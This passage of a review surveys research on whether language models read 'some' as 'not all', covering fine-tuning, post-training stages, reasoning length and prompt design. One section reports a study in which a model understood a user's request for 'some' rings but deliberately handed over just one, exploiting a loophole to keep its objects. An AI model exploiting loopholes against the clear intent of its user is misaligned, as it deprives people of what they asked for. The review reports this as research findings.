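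To see how far this generalises, they retrained the DeBERTa model without one kind of scale and tested it on that kind. They also ran a version that removed only some word pairs of each kind.

| Kind of scale | Accuracy with the whole kind left out | Accuracy on left-out pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "maybe" and "certainly" | 96.2% | Not tested |
| Words like "some" and "all" | 93.4% | 98.7% |
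| Verbs | 79.7% | 66.3% |
| Adjectives | 71.5% | 97.3% |
| Numbers | 60.4% | 85.4% |

The right baseline here is 50%, even though there are four labels. If exactly one of the two sentences is negative, the answer is always "implicature" or "contradiction", and otherwise it is always "entailment" or "neutral". A model could learn this pattern from the training scales and get half the answers right without learning which word is stronger. The 60.4% for numbers is therefore weak, while the 93.4% for quantifiers means that the model usually identified the stronger word.

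Halat and Atlamaz conclude that the model did not form a general rule that works for every kind of word. But the adjective results suggest that it already had more of the necessary knowledge than this implies. Training on other adjective pairs could show the model how to use an order of strength, but could hardly teach it that "lethal" is stronger than "harmful", one of the pairs left out of training. Unless those words also appeared in other training pairs, the model must have learned their order earlier, in pre-training or in its general inference training. As in Liu, Xiang and Ding's tests, a limited amount of specific training seems to have made existing knowledge usable.

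Training on general inference made knowledge of word strength usable, but the implicature requires more than that. Halat and Atlamaz label every statement with a weaker word as implicating the denial of the stronger one. These labels ignore scalar diversity, the variation between scales in how often people draw the inference, so a model could score 100% on the Turkish data by ranking words and applying one rule. If human inference rates were added for each scale, the same held-out test could also measure whether a model knows when people draw the inference.

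## Which stages of training change how a large model reads "some"?

Post-training can greatly change how a model reads "some", and it often makes the reading more literal. In the open model OLMo-3, supervised training on examples of written reasoning roughly halved the share of pragmatic answers. In Tülu-3, the share fell during preference tuning. In a third model family, training on another model's reasoning doubled it. These are all general training stages that don't specifically teach implicature. The results complicate an earlier view that base models could hardly handle implicatures and that instruction tuning supplied the ability.

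### A yes/no test of indirect answers

The earlier view comes largely from Ruis and colleagues. In 2022 they tested models on 600 short exchanges like the one about fingerprints and gloves. In another, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work. Ruis and colleagues wrote out each exchange twice, once ending in "which means no" and once in "which means yes". A model was right if it gave the correct version the higher probability. They repeated the test with six wordings. Five people also answered each item, and human accuracy averaged 86.2%.

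| Model | Training after pre-training | No examples in prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere base, 52 billion | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere command, 52 billion | A new instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | A new instruction for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

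Guessing would give 50%. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pre-training alone had not yet produced this ability, and that the improvement came from training with a new instruction for each example. The two Cohere models give the cleanest comparison, because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. The comparison shows that tuning matters, but not which feature of the tuning does. OpenAI had not published how it trained its models.

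The two Cohere models scored almost the same without examples in the prompt, but differed by about 10 points once it contained one. Examples with random labels helped the tuned model as much as correctly labelled ones, so it must have learned from them what kind of answer to give, not how to interpret indirect replies.

A base model's low score could have a similar cause. For exchange i, we can write

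log [P(no) / P(yes)] = b + eᵢ,

where b is the model's general preference for "no" over "yes" and eᵢ is the effect of this particular exchange. If b is large, the model favours the same word every time and scores about 50%, even if every eᵢ points in the right direction. Subtracting the average log ratio from each item would remove most of this bias. GPT-3's gain of 11 points from five examples may partly reflect a smaller b, but Ruis and colleagues tried random labels only on two tuned models.

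The test also contains few items like "some students passed". Ruis and colleagues sorted 217 of the exchanges by hand and found 47 with generalized implicatures. In one, the answer to "You know all these people?" is "Some." People and most models scored higher on these than on the 94 that depended heavily on context.

### Base models have improved

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared models after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning. Each test item gives two replies with the same basic meaning, and the model has to explain what the speaker intends by one and why someone might prefer it to the other, rather than answer yes or no. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might say that they have been slacking off and need to catch up, or might reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?"

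GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and three annotators approved 650 pairs. Using each pair in both orders gave 1,300 items. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations out of 10 against the references. Across 22 models, base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the supervised version of OLMo-2 7B to its base model 73% of the time, and the preference-tuned version to the supervised one 80% of the time. For OLMo-2 32B, however, the judge preferred the base model to the supervised version 57% of the time.

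A score of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing what a fluent explanation that ignored the conversation would score. Preference tuning also teaches models to write answers that people like, so part of the later gain may come from better writing. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with people's (rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.85), but people may also reward good writing.

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They repeated the yes/no test, without examples, on newer base models. OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion, well above the 57.7% scored by the much larger GPT-3. Even Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model reached 63.8%. The exchanges had been public since 2020, so they may have been in some of the newer models' training data. Still, these scores rule out any general claim that base models cannot do the task.

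Post-training does not guarantee a high score either. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on the same collection of exchanges, with built-in reasoning off or at its minimum. In English, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 85.8%, about the same as people in the 2022 test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.8% and Llama-3.3-70B 64.9%, both below the base version of OLMo-2 7B. The prompts differed, so small gaps mean little, but the scores no longer divide neatly between base and tuned models.

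### "Some" at each stage

Kou and colleagues tracked how models read "some" across several series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used Jeretič and colleagues' template sentences. In a typical item, the model must answer whether the speaker of "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" the literal one.

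Their measure is the share of pragmatic readings. If rᵢ is the share of a model's answers to item i that are pragmatic, leaving out any that choose neither option, then over n items

R = (1/n) Σ rᵢ.

The formula for R gives accuracy for indirect answers such as Juan's, where one interpretation is correct, but not for "some", where both readings are acceptable.

To compare training stages, Kou and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same four-example prompt and compared the probabilities of the two answers, without letting the model reason first. The scales column covers pairs such as good/excellent.

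| Model and stage | "Some" | "Or" | Other scales | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 75.6% | 74.7% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| + supervised training on reasoning | 39.7% | 50.5% | 5.3% | 76.8% |
| + preference tuning | 53.8% | 48.5% | 4.6% | 75.1% |
| + reinforcement learning | 32.1% | 42.4% | 4.4% | 74.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base + reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 78.2% | 77.8% | 38.9% | 67.7% |
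| OLMo-2 7B, base | 43.6% | 31.3% | 19.6% | 69.8% |
| + supervised training | 42.3% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 73.3% |
| + preference tuning | 37.2% | 19.2% | 32.9% | 70.5% |
| + reinforcement learning | 24.4% | 16.2% | 34.4% | 70.5% |
| Tülu-3 8B, after supervised training | 46.2% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 76.5% |
| + preference tuning | 14.1% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 73.7% |
| + reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 75.8% |
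| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 41.0% | 7.1% | 32.9% | 66.7% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 85.9% | 65.7% | 46.8% | 73.7% |

During OLMo-3's supervised training stage, the share of pragmatic readings of "some" fell by 36 points, but accuracy on indirect answers rose by 10, so the model had not become worse at implicature in general. A test that combined the two kinds of item could have shown almost no change.

Kou and colleagues predicted that the literal shift would appear with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. It did appear in the main OLMo-3 series, which had already had supervised training and preference tuning. There, the figure for "some" fell from 53.8% to 47.4%, 41.0% and finally 32.1% as reinforcement learning went on. But reinforcement learning on mathematics straight from OLMo-3's base model left the figure unchanged, and a version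 with mixed rewards raised it to 94.9%. The effect of a stage therefore seems to depend on what came before it.

Training on written reasoning does not always make a model read "some" literally. DeepSeek trained the distilled Qwen model on reasoning produced by its larger R1 model, and the distilled model's share of pragmatic readings was more than twice the base model's. Kou and colleagues treat this comparison as secondary because the two models differ in more than one stage of training.

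### How far to trust the stage figures

The percentages for "some" come from only 26 items, each run three times. OLMo-3 fell from 75.6% to 39.7%, or from about 20 items to 10, and Tülu-3 fell from 46.2% to 14.1%, or from 12 items to about 4. Changes of that size are unlikely to be noise, but OLMo-3's partial recovery at preference tuning amounts to four items and could easily be chance.

A bigger worry is that training may have changed how readily a model answers "yes", which was the pragmatic answer throughout. In OLMo-3's supervised stage, the shares for "some", "or" and the other scales all fell, as they would if the model had become more inclined to answer "no". In the distilled Qwen model, all three rose. Kou and colleagues checked for this in some other experiments by rewording the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, but they report no such check for the training stages.

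OLMo-2 offers some evidence against this explanation. Between its supervised stage and the end of training, the rate for "some" fell from 42.3% to 24.4% and the rate for "or" from 31.3% to 16.2%, while the other scales stayed at about a third. A general move towards "no" should have lowered those too. OLMo-3's base model also cannot have been answering "yes" indiscriminately, because it did so much less often for the other scales than for "some".

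The base model's 39.5% on those scales is close to the average of about 41% among van Tiel and colleagues' participants, though the two sets of scales are not identical. After supervised training, the figure fell to 5.3%. Despite the similar averages, the base model may have drawn the implicature on different scales than people did. Kou and colleagues planned to test this but did not run the comparison.

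The "some" items also include reversed pairs. In one, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the answer counted as pragmatic is that the speaker believes "Some teenagers criticize Guy" to be false. I doubt many people would agree, even if they normally take "some" to mean "not all". A falling share of pragmatic answers may therefore partly mean that a model has stopped giving an odd answer. Reporting the "some" to "not all" pairs separately would settle this.

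### More reasoning, more literal answers

Models from different training stages always have different weights. Kou and colleagues avoided this difference in their main experiments by changing only how much a model reasons before it answers. Many recent models write out their reasoning first, and users can often switch this off or limit its length. Kou and colleagues compared answers given with reasoning off to answers given after the model had reasoned until it stopped on its own or reached 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). For models without a switch, they inserted an empty reasoning passage, and for some others they compared the lowest and highest effort settings.

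Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" significantly more literally. Four became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one changed only in the yes/no format. The table gives changes in percentage points for selected open and closed models. In the three-way format, the model decides whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

| Model | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three-way | "Or", three-way |
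|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | +10.3 | +23.2 | −22.8 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

With 300 items for each word instead of about 30, Qwen3-8B still fell by 37.7 points on both, so the result does not depend on the small set. But reasoning raised the model's accuracy on other kinds of inference, by 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 points on Louis and colleagues' indirect answers. When Cao and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, accuracy on indirect answers also rose, by 4.5 points on average, but literal readings made up a slightly larger share of the models' errors on other pragmatic tasks.

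This is roughly the opposite of what happens in people. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often when rushed, though researchers dispute how general these findings are. If extra reasoning affected models the way extra time seems to affect people, it should lead models to draw more implicatures. Kou and colleagues think the results fit Levinson's account better, with the model starting from "not all" and then withdrawing it. They suggest the models use their reasoning to check what strictly follows from the sentence.

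### Answers forced part-way through

To find out when a model's reading of "some" changes, Kou and colleagues cut its reasoning short at various points and made it answer immediately. With no reasoning, 35.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers about "some" were pragmatic. The share rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end. Answers about "or" followed the same pattern.

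Larger models did not all behave this way. Qwen3-14B showed the early rise for "or", but Qwen3-32B showed only the later fall. The newer Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.9% to 57.1% after 32 tokens, then fell to 0% at the end, though many of its interrupted passages were left out because they gave no valid answer.

Kou and colleagues also report that in 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's passages about "some", at least one early answer was pragmatic and the final one was literal. This is weaker evidence than the change in the average, which cannot result from sampling several answers per passage. They sampled up to eight points in each passage, and if eight unrelated answers were each pragmatic 36% of the time, at least one would be pragmatic in 97% of cases (1 − 0.64⁸).

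The cause of the change is less clear. Words that signal a turn to the literal meaning, such as "technically" or "strictly speaking", do not seem to explain most of the changes. They came before the change in only 20.6% of the passages where the reading changed, and they appeared in 39.1% of those where it did not. The early rise might also have little to do with the content of the reasoning. Inserting 128 tokens of reasoning about another sentence would show whether any text of that length has the same effect.

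### Exceptions and answer formats

Some of the exceptions come from a tendency to say "yes". With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more pragmatic answers in the yes/no format and fewer in the three-way format. It also said "yes" more often when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence, which means that much of its apparent gain was unrelated to "some". The open model Magistral-Small also gave more pragmatic answers to the original question with reasoning, but 52.9 points fewer when "no" was the pragmatic answer.

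The same check weakens one of the main results. When "no" was the pragmatic answer, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic answers by 22.7 points from almost zero. Reasoning made the model answer "no" more often under both wordings, which explains at least part of its literal shift in the yes/no format. In the three-way format, which doesn't use "yes" or "no", its pragmatic share still fell by 34 points. Of the 24 open models tested in that format, 21 became more literal on "some" or "or". But the format asks whether one sentence must be true if another is true, which invites a logical answer, and several models gave few pragmatic answers even without reasoning.

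DeepSeek-V4 may be a real exception. With reasoning, its Pro version became 8.9 points more pragmatic on "some" and 41.7 points more pragmatic on other scales. For its smaller Flash version, the increases were 16.9 and 10.8 points. Kou and colleagues tested both versions only in the yes/no format, so reasoning may just have made them more likely to say "yes". GPT-5.4 hardly changed on "some" but became 20 points more literal on "or". No published test of "some" appears to cover the models released since.

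Nearly every model reads "some" literally when asked whether a sentence is true. In *Neither True nor False* (2026), models labelled sentences true, false or neither, including sentences with "some" that are literally true. Without written reasoning, every model labelled all of these sentences true. With written reasoning, Llama-3.1 gave other answers most often, at 15%. People are more divided about such sentences, as the giraffe example showed. But the models were judging whether the sentences were true, not what a speaker would mean by them.

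Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' 46 telephone sentences provide an independent check on the effect of reasoning. The researchers let the Qwen 3 models reason for up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Accepted "not all", reasoning off | Reasoning on | "Not all" less probable after cancellation, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 100% | 80% | 83% | 96% |
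| Qwen 3 14B | 89% | 59% | 67% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 67% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 83% | 87% | 93% |

Acceptance fell in five of the six models. When Kou and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 3 8B, acceptance fell from 100% to 90% with 512 tokens of reasoning and to 65% with unlimited reasoning. Some of this decline may be unrelated to the word "some", because Qwen 3 1.7B's acceptance of "not all" fell from 100% to 50% even without the speaker's sentence.

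Reasoning also clearly helped Qwen 3 4B treat the implicature more as a hearer should. The model still accepted every "not all" interpretation, but its confidence fell after 83% of the cancelling remarks, compared with 30% without reasoning. However, more reasoning seemed to hurt in the scenarios about what a speaker knows, where gpt-oss-120b's gap shrank from 84 points at low effort to 62.5 at high effort.

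### What a literal answer says about pre-training

Later training can move a large model away from the pragmatic reading of "some". OLMo-3's pragmatic share was 75.6% in the base model but 32.1% in the finished model. Someone who tested only the finished model might wrongly conclude that pre-training never taught it the implicature and that the inference has to be learned for the task.

The interrupted answers support the same conclusion with a single set of weights. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer about half the time when stopped after 128 tokens, but almost never when allowed to finish. It had what it needed to give that answer throughout, so missing knowledge cannot explain its final literal answers. They reflect which of two permissible readings the model chooses, and both training and the wording of the question can change that choice.

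The base model could have scored 75.6% without understanding, since a fixed association between "some" and "not all" would produce the same answers. A stronger test would be whether a base model's answers vary with the strength of the inference across Degen's telephone sentences, and whether they still do after each later stage of training.

Such a test could also include the models' vectors. Liu and colleagues supposed that training on a task adds features that pre-training lacks. When OLMo-3 turned literal, supervised training may have removed information about the implicature, or it may have changed only how the last layers use that information. Durrani and colleagues found that fine-tuning left the lower layers of BERT and its relatives mostly unchanged. A researcher could train a linear probe for inference strength on the base model's vectors and apply it, unchanged, to each later checkpoint.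 If the probe still worked after the answers turned literal, post-training would have changed which reading the model chooses without changing what it represents. If the probe failed, a new one trained on the later checkpoint would show whether the information had disappeared or was encoded differently. The experiment is feasible because OLMo's checkpoints are public, but nobody seems to have published it for "some".

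## Does a missed implicature call for further training or a different question?

A missed implicature calls for further training only if the model lacks something it needs to draw the inference. If the model has what it needs but does not use it, a different question or instruction may be enough. Recent experiments mostly suggest the second case, though few of them test implicatures of "some". Part of the improvement from training on implicatures may come from learning how to answer the test.

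### Missing or unused

Suppose we ask a model whether "The soup is warm" suggests that the soup is not hot, and it answers no. The model may never have learned that "hot" is stronger than "warm". If so, rewording the question will help only if the new wording supplies that fact. Or the model may have learned this but treated the question as asking what strictly follows from the sentence. Cho describes this contrast using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion.

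If the model has the information but doesn't use it, a prompt that contains no facts about "warm" and "hot" should be able to bring out the implicature. A few dozen training examples should help nearly as much as thousands, because the model only has to learn what it is being asked. Training on some/all should also improve its answers about warm/hot without changing those about pretty/beautiful, since people rarely take "pretty" to mean "not beautiful". If the information is missing, such prompts should help little, scores should keep rising as the model sees more examples, and most of the improvement should be on the scales in the training data.

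These predictions have exceptions. A model may work out an inference on the spot, as a person can with an unfamiliar pair of words. A successful prompt therefore shows that the model had the information it needed to draw the inference, but not that its vector for "some" already encoded "not all". And a model that learns in training to always deny the stronger word will do so on new scales too, including pretty/beautiful, so the pattern across scales is more informative than the average score.

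### When the question rules the implicature out

The seven models in *Neither True nor False* labelled every sentence containing "some" as true when they answered without written reasoning, so their rate of scalar implicature was zero. The question alone may have caused this. The study is mainly about plural phrases such as "the hearts", but it includes 100 items on "some". In one of them, a card has five hearts, all red, and the model judges the sentence "Some of the hearts were red."

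The instructions made any other result unlikely. The researchers told each model to act as "a strict logician" and avoid common-sense assumptions, and they counted "true" as correct. The model also already had the information that every heart was red, so it had nothing left to infer and could reject the sentence only as misleading. I expect most people would answer "true" under those instructions.

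For similar reasons, Kou and colleagues use true/false questions only for comparison, and otherwise ask what the speaker meant or whether the sentence is an adequate description. When they asked about a speaker's beliefs, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the pragmatic answer 41% of the time. The instruction-tuned version is one of the seven models that scored zero here. Post-training may explain part of the gap, but the zero is very weak evidence that the model lacks the implicature.

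The plural sentences show that a model can also fail to use information in its prompt. If three of five hearts are red, adults often judge both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" to be neither completely true nor completely false. On average, the models answered "neither" for both sentences in only 5% of scenarios. When the researchers stated the rule in the prompt, Yi-1.5's rate rose from 1% to 56%, but Llama-3.1 8B went from calling both sentences false in 54% of scenarios to 99%. A prompt that fails to help therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information.

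### Knowing what "some" meant and acting otherwise

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a reason to misread "some". They told each model to keep as many of its objects, such as gold rings, as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for some of them. Handing over one ring satisfies the request literally, but the user almost certainly wanted more.

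Llama-3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and generally did so even when it had 10,000. But when Choi and colleagues asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it was right every time. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also always right, and they usually gave away more than one. Counting only the objects given away would therefore make Llama seem to understand "some" less well than the other two. The models' written reasoning supports the explanation that Llama understood the request and exploited a loophole, since the models that did so explicitly weighed the ambiguity and the conflict between the two goals.

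The inference here, from "some" to "more than one", may depend as much on the plural "rings" as on "some". The experiment therefore doesn't show that Llama could also identify when "some" suggests "not all".

Kou and colleagues have closer evidence from two 8-billion-parameter models. They took the models' answers after the first 128 tokens of reasoning instead of after all of it. This improved accuracy on questions about whether sentences with words like "some" were adequate descriptions, without lowering accuracy on literal questions. They didn't change the weights or the question, so the models already had the information they needed for the better answers.

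### Describing a theory in the prompt

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested whether a summary of a linguistic theory helps models interpret what people mean. They used 520 multiple-choice questions on white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and replies that break Grice's rules of conversation. In one question, a father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here," while his two children are fighting in the back of a car.

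In the two ordinary prompts, Sato and colleagues asked the model for an answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning. In other prompts, they summarised either Grice's theory or relevance theory and asked the model to reason accordingly, or gave only the theory's name. As a control, they also named an invented theory, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and hearer stand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

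| Model | Better ordinary prompt | Grice summarised | Relevance theory summarised | Grice named | Invented theory named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| phi-4 | 78.1 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.2 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 58.7 |

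The largest gain was 9.6 points, or about 50 more correct answers, for phi-4 with the summary of Grice. The summary doesn't mention children or cars, so phi-4 must already have known what the father would find unpleasant. We would expect such a gain if phi-4 had this knowledge but hadn't been using it. The content of the summary also mattered, because a full description of the invented theory lowered phi-4's score to 67.8%.

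Just naming a real theory usually added about 1 to 3 points in the larger models. Sato and colleagues suggest that the name may lead a model to use information it has already learned about the theory. But three of the six models scored higher with the invented theory's name than with Grice's, and GPT-4o scored almost as high. A gain of 1 to 3 points is also only 5 to 16 questions, so some of it may be chance.

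Even the summaries may have helped partly by revealing what kind of answer to look for. The literal interpretation is usually wrong in these questions, so a model can score higher just by relying on it less. Adding remarks that the speaker meant literally would show how much of the improvement comes from this. None of the five categories covers "some", so the experiment does not show whether the summaries would help with it.

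A prompt can also supply part of the interpretation. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) used prompts that made users' implied intentions explicit. For example, someone who says "I don't know how to start this assignment" is probably asking for help. People rated the resulting responses as more relevant and of higher quality. Hota and Jokinen present this as a way to improve conversations with models, and caution against treating it as a pure measure of what models can infer unaided.

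### Training on explanations

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on implicature itself. Their collection has about 66,200 examples of indirect answers to yes/no questions, about 45,500 of them for training. Nearly half come from Louis and colleagues' collection, and GPT-4o mini wrote the rest. Each example includes a "thought", a short explanation of why the answer means yes or no. In one test item, someone thinking of buying a flat in New York is asked whether the area is crowded and replies, "It never sleeps." A model trained with thoughts explained that the area is always busy and answered "yes", while one trained only on labels answered "no".

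Across the three models and two training methods (supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning), training with thoughts gave a macro-F1 averaging 11 points higher than training with labels alone. Much of that average comes from Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 44.8 after fine-tuning on labels and 82.3 with thoughts. Without that pair, the average advantage is about 6 points.

Llama's 44.8 was also below the 56.5 it scored before any training. Tens of thousands of correct labels should not make a model worse at the task, whether it lacked the information or had it and didn't use it, so the training settings were probably wrong for learning from labels. The learning rate was very low, and it was still rising for the first 500 of Llama's only about 710 updates. Louis and colleagues' BERT did well after training on labels from the original collection, so labels can evidently teach this task.

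A model trained on thoughts also writes an explanation before answering test questions. Sravanthi and colleagues report no scores for a model that reasons first without this training, so some of the gain may come from reasoning that the model could already do.

They also tested whether the training transferred to other tasks. The table gives macro-F1 for Gemma 2 2B after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before training | Labels only | Labels and thoughts |
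|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues' exchanges | 61.4 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
| Presupposition | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Reference (what an expression refers to) | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |
| Jeretič and colleagues' template sentences | 39.2 | 44.3 | 46.7 |

Thoughts gave an average advantage of 16 points across all the transfer tests and both training methods. The exchanges are only partly new to the model, though, because about 4,700 training examples pair questions from that same set with new answers.

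On presupposition, most of the gain seems to come from the model no longer favouring one answer. Accuracy averaged over the possible labels rose only from 50.9% with labels to 57.6% with thoughts. If there are two labels, as seems likely from these figures, guessing would give 50%. An average near 50% with a very low F1 is typical of a model that gives the rarer answer nearly every time.

On reference, the model trained on labels got 6.3% right by the same measure, down from 26.3% before training. Such a steep fall suggests unusable outputs more than lost knowledge. When Sravanthi and colleagues left out the synthetic examples, Gemma scored only 20 on yes/no questions after training on labels, which they attribute mainly to illegible text. After training with thoughts, Gemma reached 69.8% on reference, still a large improvement on 26.3%. But explanations of yes/no answers can hardly have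 taught it what expressions refer to. More likely, it could already work this out and learned to reason before answering.

Jeretič and colleagues' sentences come closest to testing "some", and thoughts improved the score on them by only about 2.5 points. Sravanthi and colleagues give one score for the whole set, so the effect on "some" itself is unknown.

Even after training, Gemma sometimes gave a final answer that didn't follow from the explanation it had just written. GPT-4o mini judged the explanation correct in 29% of the cases where Gemma's final answer was wrong. In one case, the question was whether a colleague had big plans for the weekend, and the reply was "I have a number of things to do this weekend." Gemma explained that the colleague probably had significant commitments, then answered "no".

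### Training a model on its own examples

*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested a version of this method on larger models. Qwen3-8B improved from 80.3% to 82.8% on Ruis and colleagues' exchanges but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on a multiple-choice test from the same source as Sato and colleagues' questions. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training data, which include an expanded version of the exchanges. We would expect both changes if the model had mostly learned the first test.

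Their own method uses no human labels and no stronger model. The model writes short situations, each with a question about what someone means and an answer, then discards the half it rates lowest. It answers the remaining questions with an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker could have said. The researchers keep the responses that the model judges correct and train it on them with the instruction removed. This supervised stage used only 2,759 examples for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the model judges correct.

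Across three tests, covering the exchanges, the multiple-choice questions and expressions that stand for something related, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 5.4 percentage points and Qwen3-14B gained 5.5. To find out whether comparing alternatives was responsible, Park and colleagues repeated the procedure with a general instruction to think about the speaker's meaning instead. Qwen3-14B's average rose from 78.7% to 81.7% with the general instruction and to 84.2% with the comparison, so more than half of the gain came from self-training in general. Comparing alternatives added 4.2 points on one test but only 1.2 and 2.2 on the others, where the scores had standard errors of about 2.7 and 1.4.

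These gains are better evidence than gains from labelled data that the model already had information it wasn't using, because it wrote the training examples and judged the answers itself. The researchers supplied a method of reasoning and descriptions of several kinds of implied meaning, but no answers to the test questions. The gains are also less likely to come from learning the answer format, since the training questions were open-ended and the three tests had fixed options. However, Qwen3 had already been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show that the information came from pre-training.

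Grice's hearer also gets from "some" to "not all" by comparing what the speaker said with what else the speaker could have said. Park and colleagues do not report results for "some", but Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" more literally when it reasoned. Park and colleagues' trained version of Qwen3-8B is public, so it could easily be tested on Kou and colleagues' sentences. This would show whether the original model's reasoning went wrong by ignoring these alternatives.

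### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Training can teach an inference, expose one that the model could already draw, or teach the test's answer format. Researchers could distinguish these effects by training copies of the same model on different data and testing them all on scales that none saw in training. One copy would practise that format on questions without implicatures, such as whether "Every student passed" means that Ann, a student, passed. Of the others, some would train on a few dozen implicatures and some on several thousand.

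| Training data | If the inference was missing | If it was present but unused | If the model only needed the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format, no implicatures | Little gain | Little gain | Most of the gain |
| A few dozen implicatures | Little gain | Most of the gain | Most of the gain |
| Several thousand implicatures | Large gain, mostly on scales like those in training | Little further gain | Little further gain |

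The score should be the correlation between the model's answers and how often people draw each implicature. People infer "not free" from "cheap" far more often than they infer "not happy" from "content", but a model that had only learned to negate the stronger word would treat both pairs alike. Training on "some" and "or" could hardly teach it the difference, so if the correlation on adjectives rose after that training, the model must have learned something about them earlier.

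One more copy of the model could learn an invented rule, such as that "some students passed" means an even number passed. This rule would serve as a control for fine-tuning, as Hewitt and Liang's random labels do for probes. If the model learned the invented rule as quickly as the real implicature, its speed on the real one would be no evidence of earlier knowledge. Repeating the comparison on both a base model and its finished version would show whether any earlier knowledge came from pre-training.
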